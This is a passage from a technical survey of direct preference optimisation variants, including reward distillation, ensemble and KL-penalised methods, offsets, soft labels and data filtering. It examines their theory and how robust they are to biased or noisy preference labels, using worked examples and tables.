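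Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, raise the same objection and apply it to Fisch and colleagues, among others. They note that a class of neural networks is generally not convex, so the exchange may fail for language models. They also construct a case with two reward functions that differ only in which of two rare responses is good. With a probability of at least 6%, none of the preference pairs contains either rare response, so both functions fit the data equally well and training can settle on the wrong one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small $\beta$, the resulting policy then earns at least 1/16 less than one that always gives a common, safe response. A larger $\beta$ reduces the guaranteed shortfall, but only in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of pairs.

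Their target is DPO with an added supervised loss. This is closer to p-DPO than to an ensemble, but the flawed step is the same. The paper by Fisch and colleagues went through open review and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with the theorem and proof in this form.

### Repairing the theorem with weighted averages

Theorem 2 does hold if the set contains all weighted averages of its members. Adding these averages doesn't make the objective more pessimistic. A policy's value under a weighted average of reward models is the same weighted average of its values under the individual models, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those values. In the example, the equal mixture of the two models scores both responses zero, so its optimal policy is the reference policy, and the theorem gives the right answer.

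The exact solution for an ensemble is therefore to distil a weighted average of the members, with the weights that bring the resulting policy closest to the reference. This can differ greatly from distilling the most convenient member. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely responses, and $\beta$ is 1. One reward model gives a margin of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the other gives 0 on the first and 2 on the second.

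| Policy | Value under one model | Value under the other | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled from one model | 0.22 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Distilled from the average of both | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Here the average is better than the reference under both models, but the choice given by Theorem 2 for the original pair of models is worse than the reference under one of them.

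When ensemble members differ only in their random seed, no member differs systematically from the rest over many prompts, so exchanging their weights leaves the average divergence unchanged. Since the divergence is also convex in the weights, equal weights minimise it. The pessimistic objective then leads to distilling the plain mean, which ignores disagreement on individual pairs. Weights matter when members differ systematically, as the five length-biased models of Fisch and colleagues do.

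Finding the weights, one per reward model, is a small optimisation problem. It requires scored samples from the reference policy, and at small $\beta$ the estimate would be noisy because a few high scores dominate it. Fisch and colleagues train the policy with a different loss.

### The relaxed loss and its KL penalty

A neural network can't reproduce a reward model's margins exactly, so Fisch and colleagues replace the requirement to match one member with a loss that rewards coming close:

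$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r, \pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}$ is the squared loss of d-DPO, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms have different effects, and the penalty's effect is easier to see when the training pairs don't cover every response.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A probability 0.01 and B probability 0.04. The squared loss is zero whenever A is 1.24 times as probable as B. The forward KL divergence differs among the policies that satisfy this condition.

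| Probability of A | Probability of B | Squared loss | Forward KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000124 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.0124 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 0.0277 | 0.0223 | 0 | 0.013 |

The policy in the last row is the best of all policies with zero squared loss. It keeps the total probability of A and B at 0.05, as under the reference policy, and changes only how they share it. All other responses keep their old probabilities. Pessimism should have this effect here, since no evidence links A or B to any other response. With any positive $\gamma$, the penalty selects this policy over the others in the table, which distillation from one reward model does not do.

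The penalty has much less effect on responses that the pairs cover. For two equally likely responses with a target margin of 3 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal margin is 2.998 when $\gamma = 0.01$, the highest value that Fisch and colleagues used in their main experiments. The optimal margin falls to 2.78 when $\gamma = 1$ and to 1.45 when $\gamma = 10$.

The forward direction also keeps training offline. Apart from a constant, the forward KL divergence is the average of $-\log\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses from the reference policy. Minimising it is therefore supervised training on the reference policy's responses, and the reference doesn't change during training. Fisch and colleagues also tried computing the penalty on responses from the preference dataset, but got slightly better results overall with samples from the reference.

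### Proposition 4: a tolerance around each reward model

Proposition 4 of Fisch and colleagues connects the relaxed loss to Theorem 2. It states that for any positive and finite $\gamma$ there is a tolerance $\lambda$ such that the policy that minimises the relaxed loss is also the policy closest to the reference among those allowed by a larger set,

$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma = \bigcup_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta\tilde r)^2\big] \le \lambda\Big\},$$

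where $\Delta r$ is the margin that $r$ gives to a pair. The set contains every reward function whose margins are close, on average, to those of at least one member.

Let $\lambda$ be the squared loss of the policy that minimises the relaxed loss. If another policy had a squared loss no greater than $\lambda$ and were closer to the reference, it would have a lower relaxed loss, which is a contradiction. The choice of $\gamma$ determines $\lambda$, which may be tiny. In the example with a target of 3, $\lambda$ is 0.000005 at $\gamma = 0.01$, 0.05 at $\gamma = 1$ and 2.4 at $\gamma = 10$. If the true reward's margins typically differ from the model's by 1, the mean squared difference is 1, so of these three penalties only $\gamma = 10$ would allow for the true reward.

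The proposition also shows that part of the guarantee still holds with a single reward model. In that case, $\mathcal{S}_\gamma$ is convex, because the average of two reward functions close to the same target is also close to it. The minimum and maximum can then be exchanged, at least for a policy that can represent any distribution, so the relaxed loss solves a max-min problem. With several reward models, the set consists of a separate region around each of them, and the gaps between the regions reintroduce the flaw in Theorem 2.

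### e-DPO step by step

e-DPO is the relaxed loss applied to an ensemble. It runs as follows:

1. Train $K$ reward models on the preference data. Fisch and colleagues used the five length-skewed subsets described earlier.
2. Score both responses in every pair with every member and store the $K$ margins.
3. Draw responses from the reference policy for the KL penalty.
4. For each mini-batch of pairs, compute the policy's implicit margins. For each member, average the squared differences between its margins and the policy's over the batch.
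5. Keep only the smallest of these $K$ averages, add $\gamma$ times the KL penalty, and update the policy on the sum.
6. Repeat the last two steps with the next mini-batch.

In the main experiments, $\gamma$ rose steadily from 0.0001 to 0.01 over 10,000 steps, though a constant value later worked about as well. The paper defines $\gamma$ as $\beta/\alpha$ where it presents the loss, but as $\alpha/\beta$ where it describes the experiments. In both, $\alpha$ is the weight of the squared loss. It is simplest to implement $\gamma$ as a single number.

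The other variants drop one or more parts of this loss.

| Method | Reward models | Loss on the pairs | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | DPO loss | No |
| p-DPO | None | DPO loss | Yes |
| d-DPO | One | Squared | No |
| dp-DPO | One | Squared | Yes |
| e-DPO | Several | Smallest of the squared losses | Yes |

### What the minimum in the loss selects

The minimum in the max-min objective selects the reward model under which the policy does worst, whereas the minimum in the e-DPO loss selects the one the policy already matches best, which may be the one most favourable to it. Without the KL penalty, the e-DPO loss would not be pessimistic, because the policy distilled from any one ensemble member has zero loss for that member and all of these policies would tie. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference.

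Early in training, the easiest ensemble member to match is the one with the smallest margins. Matching it is a rough substitute for staying close to the reference, but small margins don't show that a reward model is accurate. If a badly trained reward model gave every pair a margin near zero, e-DPO would select it in nearly every early batch, and the policy would hardly move. e-DPO therefore needs its members to be on a common scale before training.

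The penalty may be too weak to move the policy away from a margin it reached early in training. If the policy has settled at the margin of 3 in the opening example, the squared loss must first rise to 1.56 before the policy can return to 0.5, while at $\gamma = 0.01$ the penalty for staying at 3 is less than 0.01. In practice, the starting point and the order of the batches probably affect the final margin more than the penalty does.

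Taking the minimum per mini-batch also makes the selected member depend on which pairs fall into the same batch. Suppose the policy is still at zero and a second pair joins the first in a batch.

| Reward model | Margin on pair 1 | Margin on pair 2 | Squared loss on pair 1 | Squared loss on pair 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.04 | 4.52 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.13 |
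| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.63 |

If the two pairs are in separate batches, pair 1 trains the policy towards a margin of 0.5 and pair 2 towards 0.2, both in favour of the chosen responses. If they are in the same batch, model 3 has the lowest average loss, and both pairs train the policy to favour the rejected responses. Larger batches make the selection more consistent, and Fisch and colleagues used 16 pairs per batch. But whenever the selected model differs between batches, the final policy is shaped by several reward models, and Theorem 2 wouldn't describe it even if the theorem's proof were sound.

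e-DPO may still work. Matching the least demanding of several targets is a reasonable way to avoid extreme margins, and it can protect the policy from an ensemble member that has memorised a wrong label. But it is a different mechanism from maximising the worst case. One can check the worst case after training by sampling responses from the policy and the reference, scoring them with every member, and comparing each member's average scores for the two. If the policy's average is lower than the reference's under any member, the reference is better under the max-min objective.

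### dp-DPO and p-DPO

dp-DPO has the firmest theoretical support of the pessimistic variants, since the tolerance around a single reward model is a convex set. Its results still depend on that model. If the reward model ranks brevity above quality on every pair, all the reward functions within a small tolerance will do the same.

p-DPO needs no reward model. It adds the forward KL penalty to the ordinary DPO loss, which gives the margin a finite optimum. In the case with two equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$, the optimal margin is $\log\big((2+\gamma)/\gamma\big)$.

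| $\gamma$ | Optimal margin | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

p-DPO selects the policy closest to the reference among those whose DPO loss is close to the minimum, by the same reasoning as in Proposition 4. Very large margins reduce the DPO loss so little that a small penalty outweighs the reduction. If the policy can represent any distribution, the corresponding set of rewards is convex, because the DPO loss is a convex function of the margins. Huang and colleagues' counterexample applies when the policy can represent only some distributions, as is true of any real language model.

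The finite margin in p-DPO is the same for every pair with only one label, so p-DPO shares IPO's weakness on near-ties and flipped labels. Fisch and colleagues find that it has one advantage over IPO. Suppose the data record that response 3 beats response 2 and that response 2 beats response 1. If IPO's target for each comparison is one unit, it places response 3 two units above response 1. Adding a comparison in which response 3 beats response 1 should strengthen this conclusion, but IPO's target for that gap is also one unit, so the gap shrinks to 1.33. In a numerical experiment with three responses, the extra comparison had no perceptible effect on p-DPO.

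### Distance from the reference as a measure of doubt

All the pessimistic variants use distance from the reference policy as a stand-in for uncertainty about the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that KL regularisation is needlessly pessimistic because it can rule out good policies far from the reference.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, find that staying close to the reference can give too little protection. In one of their examples, a good response appears in many comparisons and a bad one in very few. If their rewards differ by one, the bad response still has a 27% chance of winning a comparison. They prove that in such a case DPO, IPO and some other methods have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best policy is close to the reference.

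They also study the opposite case, in which a good response that the reference policy often gives loses its only comparison. Adding a supervised loss on the dataset's chosen responses doesn't prevent the damage, because the good response isn't one of them. Samples from the reference policy would include it, which is another reason to compute the KL penalty on those samples.

Both criticisms can be right. The KL divergence does not depend on how much evidence supports a change. If two responses start out equally likely, raising the probability of either by the same amount incurs the same penalty, even if one won fifty comparisons and the other won a single comparison by luck. Reward models trained on different samples of the data can distinguish the two cases, because they will tend to agree about the first response and disagree about the second.

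Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build such differences into the set of rewards. They estimate each response's reward $\hat r$ and an uncertainty radius $\kappa$, and allow any reward between $\hat r - \kappa$ and $\hat r + \kappa$. This set is convex. Under their objective, which has no comparison with the reference policy's average reward, the worst case is always $\hat r - \kappa$, so the solution is simply

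$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(\hat r(x,y) - \kappa(x,y))/\beta}.$$

Without that comparison, equal uncertainty about two responses cancels out. If their rewards differ by 0.8 and each is uncertain by 0.3, subtracting 0.3 from both leaves the margin at 0.8. Under the max-min objective of Fisch and colleagues, the least favourable rewards would lower the better response's score by 0.3 and raise the other's by 0.3, shrinking the margin to 0.2. The method of Ahmed and colleagues therefore shifts probability from responses with uncertain rewards to those with more certain ones, but it doesn't make the policy more cautious when all the rewards are equally uncertain.

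They derive $\kappa$ from how often each response appears in comparisons and how well those comparisons connect it to the other responses. Their guarantee requires a chain of comparisons between any two responses to the same prompt. Typical preference data consist of separate pairs, so the radius would have to come from another source, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores.

### How large the set should be

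The worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the true reward is neither a member of the set nor a weighted average of its members. The damage depends on how the policy exploits the errors that the members share. Suppose that every member overrates answers written as lists by 1 point, and that training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 70%. Every member then overestimates the policy's advantage by 0.5 points.

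The set of reward models is too large when some weighted average of its members gives all the responses to each prompt the same score. The least favourable reward is then the same for every response to a prompt, so departing from the reference policy only incurs the KL penalty, and the best policy is the reference itself. Adding a single model can cause this if it scores every response zero or if its scores are the exact negative of another member's.

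The result depends on how different the members are, and their number has only an indirect effect. Adding a duplicate of an existing member would shift a plain average but leaves the max-min solution unchanged. Adding members with independent errors makes extreme disagreement more likely, which has a large effect if developers take the worst case separately for each pair, because the cautious policy then moves only when all the members agree on which response is better. For pairs with a true margin of 0.8, if the members' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, three members would fail to agree on half of the pairs, five on 70% and ten on 91%.

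The max-min objective avoids most of this because it averages over prompts before taking the minimum, so independent errors on different prompts largely offset one another. e-DPO lies between the two extremes, since it selects a member for each mini-batch. A large ensemble is also more likely to contain a member with unusually small margins, which e-DPO would match first. Developers who use e-DPO should therefore check how often it selects each member, and examine any member it selects for nearly every batch before trusting the resulting policy.

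## Using reward scores and disagreement to discount doubtful pairs

A lighter use of reward models keeps the DPO loss and uses the scores only to adjust how much each pair counts. DPO already weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the policy's implicit margin. Scores from one reward model, or the disagreement among several, can be used to raise or lower that weight, soften the label or remove the pair.

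### Offsets

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the policy's margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_c - s_r).$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the main experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. For a score gap $d$, the loss simplifies to $\log(1 + d\,e^{-m})$, which is the DPO loss when $d = 1$. At the start of training, the pair's weight is $d/(1+d)$, or 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2, so pairs with nearly equal scores have less influence. But the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so an offset slows overfitting to a doubtful pair without preventing it.

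The gains were clearest when data was scarce. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared many runs on reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 pairs, every run on the Pareto frontier used an offset. In a second task, reducing toxic text, DPO barely helped with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut toxicity by almost half. Results on summarisation were weaker. The offset version won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures, and with 100 prompts per temperature, only the 62% result is distinguishable from chance.

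None of these experiments tested wrong labels, because the scores determined which response was labelled as chosen. A flipped label would give a negative gap, which has no logarithm. Using the raw gap as the offset avoids this problem.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the verdict "A beat B" with a probability $\hat p$ that A is better. If a reward model supplies it as $\hat p = \sigma(s_c - s_r)$, the loss is

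$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is cDPO with a different amount of label smoothing for each pair. It is also equivalent to reward distillation with the Bernoulli KL divergence, so it sets a finite target as well as changing each pair's weight.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes geometric DPO, which multiplies the margin by a confidence factor inside the DPO loss: $-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big)$. A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect, whereas cDPO would train the policy towards a margin of zero on it. The table gives the weights for a pair with a score gap of 0.8 ($\hat p = 0.69$). A negative weight reduces the margin.

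| Policy's margin | DPO | cDPO with soft label | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.26 | 0.09 |

Geometric DPO discounts the pair early in training, but once the margin exceeds about 2, it gives the pair more weight than DPO does. It has no finite target either.

This mattered less than one might expect in experiments with PaLM 2-XS. On a planning dataset from which the researchers had removed the most confident labels, geometric DPO's answers beat those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, 86.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for DPO and 68.6% for cDPO. The paper attributes this to the models always generating their most probable answer. A moderate target can fit the preferences well and still leave a poor answer most probable if the reference policy strongly favoured it. Consistent with this, cDPO classified preferences best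 on average but wrote worse text.

An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The hard labels for DPO came from the same probabilities, so no label contradicted the judge. Like the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the experiment shows that finite targets can reduce performance on clean data, but it does not show how they perform on noisy data.

### Filters

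The simplest way to discount a pair is to drop it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by how strongly reward models supported the recorded label. The bottom 20% of pairs harmed a newly trained reward model, and flipping their labels helped it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model contradicted a non-negligible share of the labels in most task categories of open DPO datasets.

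*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data. One method trained eight reward models on the dataset with different seeds and averaged their margins for each pair. It then removed or flipped the pairs with the lowest averages, using whichever share from 10% to 40% worked best. Another method removed or flipped a pair when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained policies' responses.

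| Dataset | No cleaning | Own ensemble, remove | Own ensemble, flip | Public models, remove | Public models, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs was usually safer than flipping them, because flipping a correctly labelled pair adds an error to the data instead of just losing the pair. The ensemble trained on the dataset helped little, as one would expect, since its members differed only in their seed and learned from the labels they were meant to check. The public models provided evidence from outside the dataset, although they may share some preferences with the reward model used for scoring.

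Filtering may help partly for reasons other than catching wrong labels. One method in the comparison ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. GPT-4o judged that the policy trained on this subset won or tied against the policy trained on uncleaned data in 76% of cases on Anthropic-HH and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Majority voting with removal reached 71% and 77%.

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) filter out pairs with poor chosen responses rather than wrong labels. At the start of each pass through the data, the policy generates a response to every prompt. If a reward model scores that response above the chosen one, they drop the pair permanently. They reason that raising the probability of a bad chosen response takes probability from every better answer, while lowering the probability of a good rejected response leaves many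 other good answers.

On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, where the starting model generated three quarters of the responses, the filter raised a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's win rate against that model from 54% to 63%. On the harmlessness prompts, the win rate rose from 89% to 94%. Another reward model had labelled the generated pairs, so label noise was again absent. The filter does not use the rejected response, so it catches a flipped label only if the response wrongly marked as chosen is worse than what the policy already generates.

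### One pair with a correct and a flipped label

In the table's example, a reward model scores the better of two responses 0.8 higher than the other, and the policy starts with a margin of zero. The initial push is the pair's weight, counted as positive if the push favours the better response. The offset is the raw score gap, and the filter removes pairs whose label contradicts the scores.

| Method | Correct label: initial push | Correct label: final margin | Flipped label: initial push | Flipped label: final margin |
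|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | +∞ | −0.50 | −∞ |
| Offset | 0.69 | +∞ | −0.31 | −∞ |
| Soft label | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| Filter | 0.50 | +∞ | 0 | None |

The offset weakens the effect of a flipped label but still trains the policy in the wrong direction. The soft label gives the same result whether or not the label is flipped, because it uses the reward score instead of the annotator's choice. The filter drops the flipped pair, so the policy learns nothing from it, but keeps DPO's full push when label and score agree. All three methods depend on the reward model not having learned the flipped label. If it did, and scores the worse response 0.8 higher, the offset increases the push in the wrong direction to 0.69, the soft label sets a target of 0.8 in that direction, and the filter keeps the pair.

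### Selecting pairs by explicit and implicit margins

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, select pairs from which the policy still has much to learn. Their alignment potential metric is

$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big|,$$

where $r$ is the explicit reward and $\hat r$ the implicit one. A high value means that the reward model sees a clear difference and the policy does not. Because DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, they use the one from SimPO, which is $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token.

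The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the gap would be 11.7 and the pair would look extremely valuable, but with them it is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general instructions, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points, respectively.

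The same absolute values prevent the metric from detecting flipped labels, since swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves both terms unchanged. This didn't matter in the experiments because the reward model had assigned the labels. On human data, a pair could rank near the top even if the reward model scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Developers would first have to remove pairs whose labels contradict the scores.

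### AMaPO: an offset without a reward model

In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) compute the offset from the policy itself. They take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the SimPO margins in each batch. A pair whose margin $a$ is above $\mu$ gets no offset. For a pair with $a$ below $\mu$, they set $\gamma = \mu(\mu - a)/s$, assuming a positive mean, and use the offset $\beta e^{\gamma}$.

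This directs training towards pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, which include flipped pairs if the policy is good. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and $\beta$ is 3, about the best value in the paper. A flipped pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88 without an offset and practically 1 with it. The difference is larger once training has moved the margin to 0, when the weight is 0.5 without an offset but still almost 1 with AMaPO.

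On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B base model had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.4% with AMaPO, compared with 22.0% with SimPO. Deng and colleagues did not add label noise, and acknowledge that noise could affect their estimate of the right offset. They also describe FocalPO, which does the opposite of AMaPO and gives less weight to misranked pairs. That should work better for flipped labels, but it would also neglect correct labels on difficult pairs. The policy's margin alone isn't enough to tell flipped labels from difficult pairs, though some methods, such as the one in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), try to reweight pairs without a reward model.

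### Uncertainty penalties: the additive form

An ensemble can provide a measure of uncertainty as well as a score. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, by Houliston, Pace and colleagues, replaces the reward $r$ in the RLHF objective with $r - u$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores for a response. The optimal policy has the same form as in Ahmed and colleagues' method, with $u$ as the uncertainty radius. Repeating DPO's derivation with this policy adds $u$ to each implicit reward, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m + u_c - u_r)$.

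Equal uncertainties cancel here too, leaving the DPO loss unchanged however doubtful the pair is. The initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if only the chosen response is uncertain ($u_c = 1$), and rises to 0.73 if only the rejected response is uncertain ($u_r = 1$). This weighting is pessimistic about rewards but doesn't discount doubtful labels.

The paper's figures suggest that the cancellation may have been complete. The paper describes converting the two scores in each pair into probabilities of winning, which add up to one. If one ensemble member gives the chosen response 0.7, it gives the rejected one 0.3, so the standard deviation across members is always the same for both. On the test data, the average standard deviations of chosen and rejected responses agree to nine decimal places. If training used the same probabilities, the additive penalty was zero on every pair, apart from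 rounding errors.

A third version, which the paper calls absolute, uses $u_c + u_r$, so the two terms can't cancel. The standard deviation of the ensemble members' margins would be a more direct measure. The paper also proposes a penalty equal to the estimated probability that the rejected response is better. This penalty comes closest to detecting a flipped label, but the paper reports no results for it.

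### The multiplicative form

Houliston and colleagues prefer to multiply the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. The same derivation leads to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(e^{u_c/\tau}\,\hat r_c - e^{u_r/\tau}\,\hat r_r\Big),$$

but only after they drop the partition function $Z$, which no longer cancels when the uncertainties differ. They justify this by saying that $Z$ is close to 1 in practice. One can in fact make $Z$ equal to 1 by adding a suitable constant to all the rewards for a prompt, since preferences don't fix that constant. Some rewards must then be negative, unless all are zero. Multiplying a negative reward by a factor below 1 raises it, so the penalty makes bad responses more attractive when their rewards are uncertain.

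The gradient raises another problem. It is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\tilde m)\Big(e^{u_c/\tau}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - e^{u_r/\tau}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\Big),$$

where $\tilde m$ is the difference inside the loss. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so $\sigma(-\tilde m)$ is 0.5 whatever the uncertainties. The exponential factors are greater than 1 and enlarge the step. At the 30% setting, which gave the best result, a response of average uncertainty has a factor of 1.3, and one twice as uncertain has a factor of 1.69. The most doubtful pairs therefore have the strongest influence at the start, although the purpose of the method is to dampen them.

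If both responses have the factor 1.3, the penalised weight drops below DPO's only when the margin exceeds about 1.1. On a flipped pair where the policy favours the better response by 2, the penalised weight is 1.21, compared with 0.88 for DPO. Multiplying the pair's whole loss by $e^{-u/\tau}$ would be simpler and would reduce the pair's influence at every margin.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Houliston and colleagues trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a different random 90% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH. The reward models averaged 67% accuracy on test pairs. The policies were GPT-2 Medium models with 355 million parameters, trained first on the chosen responses and then with DPO or a penalised version of it. The table gives the mean rewards of the policies' responses to 500 test prompts, and to the 50 prompts whose dataset responses had the most uncertain scores. For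 each penalty, it shows the 30% setting.

| Responses from | 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive penalty | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Dataset, chosen | 0.306 | −0.350 |

The gap of 0.100 between DPO and the multiplicative penalty is too large to be chance, given standard errors of about 0.011 on the 500 prompts. But DPO had improved on its starting model by only 0.025, so it may have been undertrained, and a method with larger gradients could score higher just by learning faster. When both responses are equally uncertain, the multiplicative loss is the DPO loss with a larger $\beta$. At average uncertainty, the tuned $\beta$ of 0.6 becomes 0.78, but the baseline search tried only 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. A DPO run at 0.78 would be the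 obvious control. Larger gradients can't explain every improvement over DPO, however, since the absolute penalty shrinks them and also scored slightly higher.

The same ensemble supplied the penalties and scored the results. The paper cites the ensemble's 67% accuracy to defend these scores. The penalties use only the members' disagreement, so the policies did not train directly on the scores used to evaluate them. But if all five members overrated a response equally, it would receive no penalty and would look better in the results than it is.

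The samples suggest that such errors were serious. For a prompt asking which herbs could cure cancer, the dataset's chosen response warned against relying on herbs and scored 0.65. A policy trained with a weak additive penalty produced a jumbled list of remedies, including barbiturates and "Lampshade", that scored 3.13. On the 50 most uncertain prompts, the ensemble even rated DPO's responses above those that human annotators had chosen. Showing that the multiplicative penalty improved the text would require an independent judge.

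## Testing whether the policy has become more robust

A training method is more robust if the quality of its policies falls less when the preference data gets worse. If flipping some labels lowers one method's win rate from 60% to 50% and another's from 50% to 48%, the second method is more robust, even though the first has a higher win rate at both noise levels. A good test trains every method on several versions of the same data with different amounts of noise, and compares the policies with a judge that played no part in training.

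### The main experiment

Fisch and colleagues tested reward distillation on their length-skewed pairs of TL;DR summaries. They used seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share of pairs where the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. A summary counted as longer only if it had at least 10% more tokens than the other. They used the same "oracle" reward model to label the pairs and to evaluate the final policies.

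On each set they compared DPO and IPO with their own four variants. They trained every PaLM 2 XS policy first on human-written summaries, then on each preference pair about five times. Reward models trained on a full set went through each pair about six times, so distillation apparently didn't depend on keeping their scores moderate by stopping after one pass.

Each trained policy then summarised unseen posts. The table shows how the methods ranked by the oracle's average score.

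| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Best method | Comparison with DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | Usually e-DPO | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat both |
| 60% | No method singled out | None reported as significant |
| 70% and 80% | d-DPO | d-DPO beat both |

The differences from DPO and IPO in the first and last rows were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Gains over the starting policy were also sizable at every level of skew. The 60% set is the closest to the unselected data, in which the longer summary won 61% of the time, so the advantage of distillation was clearest where selection had distorted the data most.

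p-DPO, which adds the KL penalty to DPO without any reward model, had no advantage over the distillation methods. The penalty did have an effect: it reduced both the fall in the probability of the dataset's responses and the growth of the KL divergence from the reference. Reducing these warning signs was evidently not enough to match distillation. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself is important.

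### How strong is this evidence?

The significance tests account for the limited number of test summaries, but not for the randomness of training. Fisch and colleagues found in pilot studies that the random seed made relatively little difference, but they could not check this for every method and setting. The seven training sets provide some replication. d-DPO was significantly better than DPO on six of them, and if each method were equally likely to win each comparison, six or more wins out of seven would occur 6% of the time. However, the training sets overlap, so they are not fully independent.

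The choice of judge may also have favoured distillation. Fisch and colleagues started all their reward models from PaLM 2 XS, presumably including the oracle that served as judge. An explicit reward model with the same architecture as the judge can learn to imitate its scores more easily than a policy, which has to express them through token probabilities. Repeating the evaluation with a judge built on a different language model would show how much this mattered.

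Length is another concern, because the oracle favoured longer summaries and Fisch and colleagues don't report how long the policies' summaries were. When the training data favoured shorter summaries, a method could have scored higher just by producing longer ones. That would be a real improvement by the oracle's standard, but readers might not find the summaries better.

Fisch and colleagues also used validation data to choose $\beta$, which controls how close the policy stays to its reference, from seven values for each DPO variant. The best value was higher, holding the policy closer, when shorter summaries won more often. If the validation measure was the oracle's score, a developer with only skewed labels could not have chosen $\beta$ this way. This tuning may make all the methods look more robust than they would be in practice, though it doesn't favour one over another.

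### Correct labels and a misleading selection

Every label in the seven training sets agrees with the oracle that judged the policies, so the experiment tests selection bias. Its results don't show that a policy trained with d-DPO or e-DPO would resist annotators' mistakes.

The d-DPO result seems more likely than the e-DPO result to carry over to flipped labels, because nothing in d-DPO's design is specific to length, whereas e-DPO's varied length mixtures don't reduce random flips.

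### Pessimism or knowledge of the bias?

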